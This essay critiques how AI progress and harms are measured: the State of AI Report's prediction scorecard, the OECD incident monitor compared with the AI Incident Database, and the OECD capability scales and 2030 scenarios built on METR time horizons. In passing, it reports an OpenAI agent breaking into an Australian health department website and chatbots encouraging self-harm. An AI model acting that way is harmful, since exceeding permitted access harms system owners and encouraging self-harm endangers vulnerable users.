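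The website also promises that verdicts never quietly change, but the post gives reason to question that. According to the post, the State of AI Report graded two of its 2024 predictions "no", one about a sovereign investment in an American lab and one about a softer start for the European Union's AI Act. The scorecard now lists both as partials. If the post reported the verdicts correctly, someone has since raised them. The change adds just over one percentage point to the half-credit score and does not affect the strict one.

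The post also quotes a shorter version of a 2025 prediction about President Trump. In that version he only had to issue an "unconstitutional" order against state AI laws, while the scorecard requires the Supreme Court to rule the order unconstitutional. If the State of AI Report did change the wording, it made the prediction harder to fulfil.

The 2022 State of AI Report had a "Bonus" slide that revisited six earlier predictions, "better late than never", and marked five of them "Yes". One of these was the 2018 prediction that a rich country would block an American or Chinese company from buying a leading machine-learning firm. As evidence, the slide cited Britain and others blocking Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm. In fact, as State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* now describes it, Nvidia and Arm's owner, SoftBank, ended the deal themselves, citing regulatory challenges.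 The current scorecard ignores the bonus grades and still counts that prediction as a miss.

### Why a hit rate means little without base rates

To judge a forecaster's record, we need to know how likely each event was when the forecaster predicted it. The sum of those probabilities is the expected number of hits. Suppose one forecaster makes ten predictions that each have a 90% chance of coming true, and eight do. That is slightly worse than the nine expected. If another forecaster makes ten predictions that each have a 20% chance and four come true, that is half as many hits as the first forecaster got, but twice the two expected.

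The State of AI Report itself argues that its predictions should not be judged against a coin flip, because most of them concern unlikely events. It adds that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

Their record supports them on the second point. Only five of the 69 predictions say that things will stay as they are or that an expected change won't happen:

- deep learning keeps its dominance (2018)
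- no self-driving car company drives more than 15 million miles in a year (2019)
- Nvidia does not complete its purchase of Arm (2020)
- global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments (2023)
- no challenger makes a meaningful dent in Nvidia's position (2024)

Four of these were hits and the other was a partial hit. The self-driving prediction was very safe, since the leading company, Waymo, drove 1.45 million miles, less than a tenth of the limit. The State of AI Report graded its own Arm prediction a hit in October 2021, four months before the deal collapsed.

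Without these five, 29 of the remaining 64 predictions were hits (45%), so safe predictions of this kind barely inflate the overall hit rate. Under the strictest regrading, 19 of the 64 were hits (30%).

It is harder to say whether the 64 predicted events were as unlikely as the authors believe. Some plainly weren't. Universities were already setting up undergraduate AI degrees when the State of AI Report predicted more of them in 2019. Its prediction that a Chinese lab would make "a significant research breakthrough" in 2018 could hardly fail, because China had so many labs and the wording was so loose. But few people would have bet in 2020 that transformers, then known for language, would soon lead in computer vision.

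The conclusion depends heavily on the average probability. If it was 50%, the expected number of hits is 34 or 35, and the official count of 33 is no evidence of skill. If it was 25%, the expected number is about 17, and luck would almost never produce 33. With the stricter count of 23, skill is uncertain even at an average of 25%, since luck would produce at least that many hits about 7% of the time if the events were independent. Lenient grading raises the average probability, because a prediction is more likely to be graded correct if near misses count.

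For the 2025 predictions, the LessWrong post collected probabilities in advance from two AI models. It gives the expected number of hits from OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro as 3.1, although the ten probabilities it lists add up to 3.4. Those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet add up to 2.5. The recorded result was 2 hits, slightly below both totals, a difference that chance easily explains. Half credit for partial hits would raise the result to 4.5, above both.

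The individual numbers are more informative. GPT-5-Pro gave a 74% chance that a Chinese lab would top a major leaderboard, while traders on Manifold, a prediction market, put it at 34%. The prediction came true when Kimi K3 took first place on a web development leaderboard. The report deserves more credit for this prediction if the traders' estimate was accurate than if the model's was. Neither the models nor a lightly traded market is a reliable source of such estimates, and one year's results can't show how difficult the predictions were in the other seven.

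The State of AI Report could easily improve on this by printing a probability beside each prediction. Its website already lets readers vote on the open predictions, and those votes could at least give future readers a rough idea of what people expected.

### How the authors explain their misses

The State of AI Report gives timing as the most common reason for its misses. It accepts that being early counts as being wrong, and says that a forecast "that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

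Timing doesn't explain many of the report's misses, and it is a convenient excuse because a prediction without a deadline can never be proven wrong. The report predicted that software built with Google's JAX framework would grow to 5% of new AI code repositories within a year, but the share stayed below 1%. It also predicted that an AI-generated video game would reach the top of the streaming site Twitch, but none came close.

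The State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* examines in detail a failed prediction that investment in humanoid robots would decline because companies were struggling to find paying customers. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $3 billion in 2025. One company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, fifteen times its valuation nineteen months earlier.

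The State of AI Report now says it confused whether the robots would sell with whether investors would keep funding the companies that make them. It may still be right about sales. A venture firm should have expected the funding to continue, since venture firms routinely back companies before they have customers.

The State of AI Report's other detailed post-mortem covers a prediction that Apple's research would speed up the spread of personal AI that runs on phones and laptops. The prediction treated Apple's good research papers as a sign that it would soon ship good products. *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* concludes that the prediction was right about the trend but wrong about the company behind it, and credits small open models from other developers for the spread of such AI. In January 2026, Apple agreed to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model to power its Siri assistant.

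Both essays conclude that the prediction combined two separate claims. One prediction in the 2025 set has the same weakness, since it combines a retailer's share of sales through AI agents with a target for advertising spending.

### The predictions for 2027

The 2026 edition makes nine predictions, and most are clearer than the previous year's. Anyone will be able to check whether Visa or Mastercard introduces a dispute rule for purchases by AI agents, or whether an American state requires businesses to accept cancellations made by agents. Checking others will require information that companies may not release, such as whether an agent has halved its failure rate after a month of work for customers.

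The predictions also differ greatly in difficulty. One is that American labs will launch products to defend against attacks by frontier AI, about which Benaich comments, "I don't see any other way around this." Another is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights, or learned parameters, of a leading lab's closed model. Each would count as one hit if it came true, though the second would be far more impressive.

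One prediction reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Neither the predictions page nor Benaich's launch essay defines AGI or explains what has to happen in 2027. The accuracy page describes every prediction as having a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but this one has at most a name and a year. It could mean that a lab will announce AGI, that most experts will agree it exists, or that a system will pass some test.

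The glossaries in the 2022 and 2024 decks defined AGI as future machines that could match and then exceed human cognitive ability "across all economically valuable tasks". Under that definition, the prediction would be a miss if people remained better at even one valuable kind of mental work. If the State of AI Report uses a looser definition when it grades the prediction in October 2027, it could call the same facts a hit.

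## OECD.AI and the counting of AI incidents

Governments fund OECD.AI and write part of its content, which is not true of the AI Index or the State of AI Report. The site is meant to help countries carry out the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, known as the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. G20 leaders based their own AI principles on them in June 2019, and other countries have since signed up. When the site launched, the OECD also agreed to work with the European Commission, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU*.

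In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Fourteen countries and the European Union had founded GPAI in June 2020, according to OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Canada and France had proposed it within the G7. The merged partnership kept the GPAI name and started with 44 countries on six continents (OECD, 2024). It combined the two bodies' expert groups and kept GPAI's support centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo (Government of Slovenia, 2024).

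The expert groups do much of the detailed work. One of them wrote the OECD's definitions of AI incidents and hazards and started the incident monitor, which the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports. The monitor gets news from Event Registry, processes it with Microsoft's cloud service, and uses OpenAI's models to determine what counts as an incident.

### A policy database that governments help to fill

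OECD.AI's policy database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National contact points add entries, and OECD analysts update them. The entry for the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025) was added and updated on the same day, while the GPAI entry was updated nine days after it was added.

The entry for the reporting framework has fields for the type of policy, the countries taking part, the start year, whether the policy is active and whether it is binding, but none for results. Officials can still use it to find out what another country has tried, which is probably what most of them want from the database.

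The OECD.AI policy database is a poor basis for comparing countries by number of policies. A government with a diligent contact point will have more entries than one that does as much but reports less. Governments also have more reason to add a new strategy than to record that an old one achieved nothing.

### How a news story becomes an AI incident

The monitor doesn't depend on governments to report anything. Its software searches the news for two kinds of event. In an AI incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

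- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

In an AI hazard, one of these harms could plausibly follow but hasn't yet. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process, in use since November 2024, that has five steps:

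1. Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor retrieves the events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition. There are about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
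3. The models then classify each article in the event from its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected. It uses three articles from different outlets, which the software picks by the outlets' rank in their own countries.
5. The software compares the new summary with those already in the monitor and finds the ten most similar. If o3-mini judges that one of them belongs with the new event, the software groups them. Otherwise it creates a new entry.

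The OECD illustrates the third step with an event that GPT-4o first labels an incident. The models then classify two of the event's three articles as hazards, and this majority overrides the original label, so the event becomes a hazard. If the models find neither an incident nor a hazard in any of the articles, they drop the event as unrelated.

The vote corrects some errors, since a full article contains more information than a summary. But it gives every article the same weight, so a misleading agency story that ten outlets reprint could outweigh one careful investigation. The OECD doesn't explain how ties are resolved. The vote also can't restore an event that the small model wrongly discarded in the second step, because discarded events don't reach the later steps.

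To find similar summaries in the fifth step, the software turns each one into a list of numbers, much as the AI Index's classifier does with words. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists a and b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Two summaries of the same crash should score close to 1 even if they use different words.

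### What the models count as harm

The definitions are broad, and the models apply them generously. In November 2026, the entries on OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's public page, included these:

| Story | Label |
|---|---|
| A fraudster used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid | Incident |
| Qantas is to cut 850 jobs as it outsources work and adopts AI | Incident |
| Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered | Incident |
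| A German official predicted that AI would cost 800,000 jobs over 15 years | Hazard |
| Microsoft lobbied against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts | Hazard |

Few people would dispute the first entry. The Qantas entry treats job cuts as a violation of labour rights, which is hard to justify when the article reports nothing illegal. The last two describe a forecast and a lobbying campaign. They meet the "plausibly" criterion, but so would almost any news about a powerful technology.

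Some labels were wrong. In April 2026 the OECD listed a South Korean securities firm's AI system as an incident because it had blocked financial fraud. The model's explanation was that preventing harm to property was a form of influence on harm. The model also labelled as an incident a tool that London's Metropolitan Police had used to find corrupt officers. The OECD seems to have noticed the problem, because by November the models' explanations mentioned "Beneficial Use" as a separate category. The published method still lists only incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

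OpenAI's models also classify stories about OpenAI. Their classifications don't seem biased in the company's favour, since in November they applied the "incident" label to a story about an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian health department website. The OECD could test for bias by having another developer's model classify the same stories.

### From 362 incidents a year to 11,000

The OECD's description of its method gives two different daily totals for AI incidents and hazards. A summary table lists "around 10" a day from the 1,000 AI events, but a note below it gives an average of 30. These rates amount to 3,650 and 10,950 a year.

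These figures can be checked against the public page, which showed about 14,557 entries in late April 2026 and 18,935 in mid-November, an increase of about 22 a day. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly 63% of all entries were incidents in the spring. At that ratio, 22 entries a day would include about 14 incidents. The figure of 10 may therefore leave out hazards or date from a quieter period. The figure of 30 is above the recent average but not absurd, since the OECD added 76 entries in about two days in November.

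The AI Index's figure is far lower. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. These figures come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate project launched in 2020. Stanford HAI also charts the OECD's count of incidents, excluding hazards. That count reached 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID recorded in all of 2025.

| Figure | What it covers | Per day | Per year |
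|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's method, note | Incidents and hazards | 30 | 10,950 |
| Growth of the OECD's page, April to November 2026 | Incidents and hazards | 22 | About 8,000 |
| Stanford HAI's chart of OECD data, six-month average to January 2026 | Incidents | 11 | About 3,900 |
| OECD's method, table | Incidents or hazards | 10 | 3,650 |
| AI Incident Database, 2025 | Incidents | 1 | 362 |

Hazards explain the difference between some of the OECD's own figures, but they can't explain why the OECD has about 11 times as many incidents as the AIID.

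### How people edit the AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AIID, whose contributors send in news articles and sometimes court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Human editors then decide whether each one describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. They define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. This is looser than the OECD's definition because it includes allegations and near misses, so the difference in definitions alone would give the AIID the higher count.

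The AIID's sources are much narrower. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions in its whole history, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The OECD's software processes that many AI events in six days. 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the AIID's submissions, and most of them had come across an article and passed it on. If a few of the keenest contributors lost interest, the yearly total could fall even if AI caused as much harm as before.

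*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AIID, and that almost all the reports are in English. The OECD's monitor covers news in many languages. Its entries for one week in November included stories from Serbia, Turkey, Bulgaria and South Korea that an American volunteer would be unlikely to see.

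Stanford HAI knows about these gaps but prefers the AIID as its main source because the AIID's records are more reliable and stable. That is a reasonable choice for a yearly chart, but the figure in "documented AI incidents rose to 362" is the number of cases that volunteers submitted and editors accepted.

The two projects are not completely independent. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, a 2022 paper about the AIID, acknowledges that the OECD's work on a shared definition greatly influenced its own. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative has written for OECD.AI and is one of Mengesha's co-authors on the comparison of the two databases, so one of the people comparing them has a stake in one of them.

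### Seventy-seven entries, three cases

The OECD's monitor also counts some cases more than once. It collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. News about a serious incident often continues for months, through an investigation, a lawsuit and a trial. For example, the entry about the OpenAI agent concerns a break-in that happened in June, but the monitor listed it under 10 November, when Australia's prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response. If the software also recorded the break-in in June, it has counted the same harm twice.

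The grouping step should catch such repeats, but it misses some that appear on the same day. On 12 November, OECD had two entries about suspected cheating with smart glasses in South Korea's tax accountant exam, one of which also covered law school exams.

Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect for one kind of harm. They searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model picked out the matching entries in each database, and the researchers then read them. They removed duplicates from the OECD's entries, as well as "composite narratives", their term for articles about a general pattern rather than a particular case.

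| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 |
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 |

The OECD's matching entries rose almost tenfold, but the number of individual cases rose only from one to three. Part of the increase in entries may also come from the new classification method, which the OECD introduced in November 2024 and is still applying to older entries. For this kind of harm, the OECD's much longer list was no more complete than the AIID's. For 2025, the AIID had one-sixth as many entries but twice as many individual cases, although its six cases include suicidal thoughts as well as acts.

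This was a single topic in one country, and it attracted many lawsuits and opinion pieces, so duplicates were probably more common than usual. A broader comparison is more favorable to the OECD. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the monitor with the AIID and a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository. It kept only OECD records in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, and merged duplicates across all three sources. It found 2,872 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026 in the AIID and AIAAIC together, and another 6,129 that only the OECD had.

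The monitor had listed 9,218 incidents by the spring, so at least a third were not kept as separate additions. This share is not an error rate, since some incidents were dropped only because the AIID or AIAAIC already had the same case. The 6,129 that remained show that much of the OECD's larger total comes from its wider search of the news, and that volunteers miss most of what the press reports.

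### One entry can hold one victim or thousands

Even a perfectly merged list would count events rather than harm. The AIID treats an ongoing episode as a single incident, whatever its size. In early 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. A week of this could count as one incident, the same as the professor's lost lecture notes, although Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour by one estimate that TIME cites.

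In the chatbot study, for example, the two AIID entries for 2024 each described one person. For the 12 entries for 2025, the language model estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all from two entries. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about chatbot characters designed to promote self-harm. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose at least five-thousandfold, mostly because OpenAI published that figure.

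### Why more news can look like more harm

The number of entries depends on four things that can change separately:

entries = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that the press covers × entries per covered harm

The third and fourth have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. In the invented example below, AI causes the same amount of harm in both years and each use becomes half as risky, but the number of entries triples.

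| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Harms | 100 | 100 |
| Share that the press covers | 10% | 20% |
| Entries per covered harm | 1 | 1.5 |
| Entries | 10 | 30 |

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the first two for chatbots and self-harm. Using figures from OpenAI and estimates of web traffic, they calculated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By this estimate, the number of conversations with bad responses rose by two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%.

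These numbers are rough. The researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and they relied on OpenAI's own account of how often ChatGPT responds badly. Their model gives only a 59% chance that use rose while the harm per use fell. But even a rough estimate of this kind gives some indication of whether chatbots were becoming safer, which the count of incidents can't.

Press coverage can also hide growing harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka note that the media prefer cases that are surprising or controversial, so a scam that shocked readers in 2023 may be too ordinary to report in 2026. TIME found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. These harms may have become rarer, or editors may have moved on to chatbots and mental health. The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that press attention affects which incidents it records.

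To account for the growth of AI news, the OECD also shows incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events. It says this percentage has fallen, even though AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention. The percentage is a useful correction to alarming headlines, but it measures safety no better than the raw count does. Suppose incidents rise from 20 to 30 a day while AI events double from 1,000 to 2,000 because reporters are writing about share prices and data centres. The percentage falls from 2% to 1.5%, even though the press reports 50% more incidents.

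Between April and November 2026, the OECD changed the description on the monitor's page from an "automated monitor of incidents and hazards" to an "automated media discourse monitor". The new description is more accurate and fits the analysis in the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of the coverage changes.

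### How accurate is the monitor?

The OECD's description of its method gives no error rate, and the OECD says it does not independently verify the information in the articles. *RiskNet* (2026) provides the nearest substitute, a test of a similar system that also extracts AI incidents from news. Its classifier labelled 93% of all reports correctly. When it labelled a report as an AI risk event, it was right 90% of the time, but it missed 24% of the reports that should have had that label.

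The OECD's models may do better or worse. They also face a harder problem, because so few of the events they process are relevant. Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 AI events are real incidents or hazards. A system that misses 24% of them finds about 15. If it also wrongly accepts 1% of the other 980, it adds about 10 false ones. Two in five entries would then be wrong, even though the system classified more than 98% of the events correctly.

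The OECD could settle this cheaply by having people check both a random sample of a few hundred entries and a sample of the events the models discarded. Until it does, the monitor is best for finding cases to read about, and its totals are only a rough guide.

### Court rulings and open submissions

The OECD plans to add two sources besides the news. One is court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. These would be far more reliable than news reports, since a judge has examined the evidence, but they often come years after the harm. The software would have to match each ruling to an old entry, and such matching is already difficult after four days.

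The other is an open submission process that lets people report incidents directly. Reports will follow the OECD's common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria. Submissions could add harms that newspapers ignore, such as a faulty credit score that affects one family. But coverage would also depend, as the AIID's does, on who takes the trouble to submit a report, and addressing 29 criteria is a lot to ask of a volunteer.

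Companies know most about their own AI failures but rarely disclose them voluntarily. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). Some may be more willing to report incidents in private. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

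Laws that require incident reports won't necessarily help the OECD either. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and doesn't require public disclosure. Governments could therefore end up with much better incident data than the OECD monitor they fund, unless they agree to share it.

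## The OECD's capability scale and its scenarios for 2030

On 3 June 2025 the OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that rate AI against human abilities, and asked researchers for criticism. In February 2026 other OECD staff used the scales in a paper with four scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030.

### Nine abilities on five levels

The OECD's education researchers developed the indicators to let governments check claims about AI without having to interpret test results themselves. The title of *From PISA to AI* refers to PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds.

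According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, work on the scales took five years. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts developed them, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The scales cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (judging one's own reasoning) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. The team also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the beta version.

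Level 1 on each scale covers things AI mastered long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability.

| Level | Problems that AI can solve |
|---|---|
| 1 | Structured problems stated in precise terms, such as equations or scheduling constraints |
| 2 | Problems in mathematics, science, medicine or engineering, stated in the field's usual terms |
| 3 | Problems described in everyday language, like the word problems in exams, and direct questions about social or ethical matters |
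| 4 | Everyday and some professional problems that the AI must first identify in a complex social setting |
| 5 | Unstructured real-world problems that cut across fields such as law and medicine and involve social complexity |

The experts used formal tests where they could. Thousands of tests exist for language, but creativity has no comprehensive benchmark and few benchmarks cover the full complexity of social interaction, so the experts rated those two abilities largely by judgement.

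The OECD also gives two versions of the rule for awarding a level. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to show "most aspects" of the level reliably, while the chapter on method requires "all aspects". The experts seem to have applied the looser rule, since they placed large language models at level 3 for language despite the models' hallucinations and weak reasoning.

### The scores for late 2024

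The experts rated the best AI systems of November 2024 at level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory. They rated the other five abilities at level 2.

The OECD explains that every score is a 2 or 3 because the experts who built the scales put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the upper levels. The scores therefore don't mean that AI was about halfway to human ability. The steps also differ between scales. For example, AI overcomes hallucination at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 on the metacognition scale.

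Each score reflects the best kind of system in that field, so no single system has all nine scores. The OECD uses AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, as its example of level 3 creativity and considers language models typical of level 2. The level 2 score for problem solving is based on specialised planning software. Language models could handle problems stated in everyday words, which is a level 3 skill, but the experts found them too unreliable for this to count.

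The problem-solving scale is also a poor measure of recent progress. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems are very hard, but they are stated in ordinary mathematical terms, so solving them requires only level 2 as the scale is worded.

The OECD argues that human abilities are a more stable yardstick than benchmarks, which it says the AI Index relies on. The fate of SWE-bench Verified supports this. But a stable scale needs new ratings. The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026, yet the scenario paper published that February used scores from November 2024. The OECD has also used the indicators to compare AI with the requirements of different occupations, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, so outdated scores could affect advice on jobs and training.

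### How the scenario paper came about

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of the research literature up to October 2025 and interviews with nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. It also uses foresight methods such as horizon scanning, which looks for early signs of change, and driver mapping, which identifies the forces behind a trend. It extrapolates existing trends to make the scenarios more concrete.

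An OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios, and delegations from nine countries gave input, as did the writing team of the International AI Safety Report. The scenarios appear in a working paper, which does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

The main uncertainties are whether larger training runs will keep producing better models, and whether training in reasoning will help in fields where a computer can't check answers as easily as it can in mathematics and programming. The paper also discusses whether AI will learn continually from experience, and how much it will speed up its own development.

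### Four versions of 2030

In "Progress Stalls", AI progress plateaus soon after 2025. The systems of 2030 are easier to use and built into more products, but they can do little that the systems of 2025 couldn't. Given detailed instructions and human review, they finish tasks that would take a person hours. They still hallucinate and have no robust way to learn new skills. The OECD compares this plateau to airliner speeds, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

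In "Progress Slows", AI becomes a useful assistant that can complete well-defined tasks lasting hours or days. It reasons like a researcher in mathematics and science but remains weak at learning new skills after release. Robots still work mostly in controlled places such as warehouses. The historical parallel is antibiotics, whose discovery slowed after the 1960s once researchers had found the easy ones.

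"Progress Continues" assumes AI improves as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025. In this scenario, AI can carry out digital projects that would take a professional about a month, while people set the goals and limits. It can learn on the job to some extent, through larger working memory and regular retraining. Robots can handle some complex tasks outside factories.

In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, learns continually, and pursues broad goals that it can revise by itself. Robots still lag behind people in many jobs. Each scenario has two variants. In this one, they are AGI, which reaches level 5 on every scale, and superintelligence, which exceeds level 5 on most scales.

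| Ability | Nov. 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
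| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Hobbs and colleagues present the November 2024 scores as the level for 2025. The stall scenario's scores therefore reflect AI progress stopping in late 2024, although its text describes progress stopping after 2025.

The authors assign no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are "not predictions".

### What the paper takes from Epoch AI and METR

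The two most important trends in the paper come from EA-rooted groups. According to Epoch AI's data, the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Epoch AI estimates that this growth can continue until 2030, which would allow a training run with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. At a fourfold increase per year, reaching that level takes 6.6 years, or until late 2029 counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Such a run might need 6 gigawatts of power, compared with the total of about 20 gigawatts used by all American data centres.

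The paper also cites research that attributes 60% to 95% of the gains from 2012 to 2023 to more compute, more data and larger models, and the rest to better algorithms. Kaplan, by contrast, says algorithms contributed most to recent progress. If that is true across the industry, a shortage of power or chips would slow AI less than the paper implies.

The paper's other main trend is METR's time horizon, which expresses AI's abilities in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports it at success rates of 50% and 80%. METR gives each AI agent many tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

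chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

The chance is 50% when t equals h. OpenAI's GPT-5, the leading model in the paper's data, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which makes b about 0.83. The curve then gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Hobbs and colleagues use the seven-month figure.

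In one place they give GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, probably a misreading of the 2 hours 17 minutes that *tdko's Shortform* reported at the time. Their calculations use the correct number.

### Extending the trend to 2030

The period from October 2025 to the end of 2030 is about 62 months, enough for almost nine doublings at seven months each. That is an increase of roughly 460-fold, which would turn GPT-5's 137 minutes into about 1,060 hours, or half a year of work for one person.

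Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios end in mid-2030, so "Progress Continues" has eight doublings, a 256-fold increase. The other scenarios assume different speeds.

| Scenario | Assumption | Doublings by mid-2030 | Paper's figure for software tasks | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Horizon doubles once more, then stops | 1 | 4 hours | 0.1 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 4 to 5 | 2 days | 1.2 |
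| Continues | A doubling every seven months | 8 | 24 days | 14.6 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | About 15 | More than 1 month | More than 18 |

The last column differs so much from the one before because the paper counts a day as 24 hours. Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives about 585 hours, which is 24 of those days but more than three months of work at 40 hours a week. The paper's summary therefore understates the extrapolation when it describes this scenario as AI doing tasks that take people a month.

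In the acceleration scenario, each doubling time is 10% shorter than the last: 7 months, 6.3, 5.7 and so on. These times sum to 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, so the horizon would become infinite in about 2031, which is impossible for a real measurement. The paper stops extrapolating at one month, on the grounds that the measure breaks down there, and calls the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling time were 30% shorter than the last, the scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it would arrive in 2034.

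They made the same calculation for six other kinds of task, using METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which warns that much of this data is less robust. The results for general computer use show how much the projections depend on the assumed rate of progress. AI's time horizon on these tasks was only 1.8 minutes but was doubling every four months. By 2030 it would be 3 minutes in the stall scenario, 3 hours in the slow one and more than a month if progress continued.

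### What happened to the stall scenario

The stall scenario's figure for software was out of date by the time the paper appeared. METR's estimate had reached 12 hours by February 2026, according to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report by the British Government Office for Science. That is well over twice the scenario's ceiling for 2030.

Later models became too capable for METR's existing tasks, and by August METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

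If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown more than 17-fold in the 15 months since GPT-5. Under "Progress Continues", it would have reached only about 10 hours by now. It is already close to the 48 hours that "Progress Slows" gives for mid-2030. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach the 585 hours of "Progress Continues" in early 2028, more than two years earlier than in that scenario.

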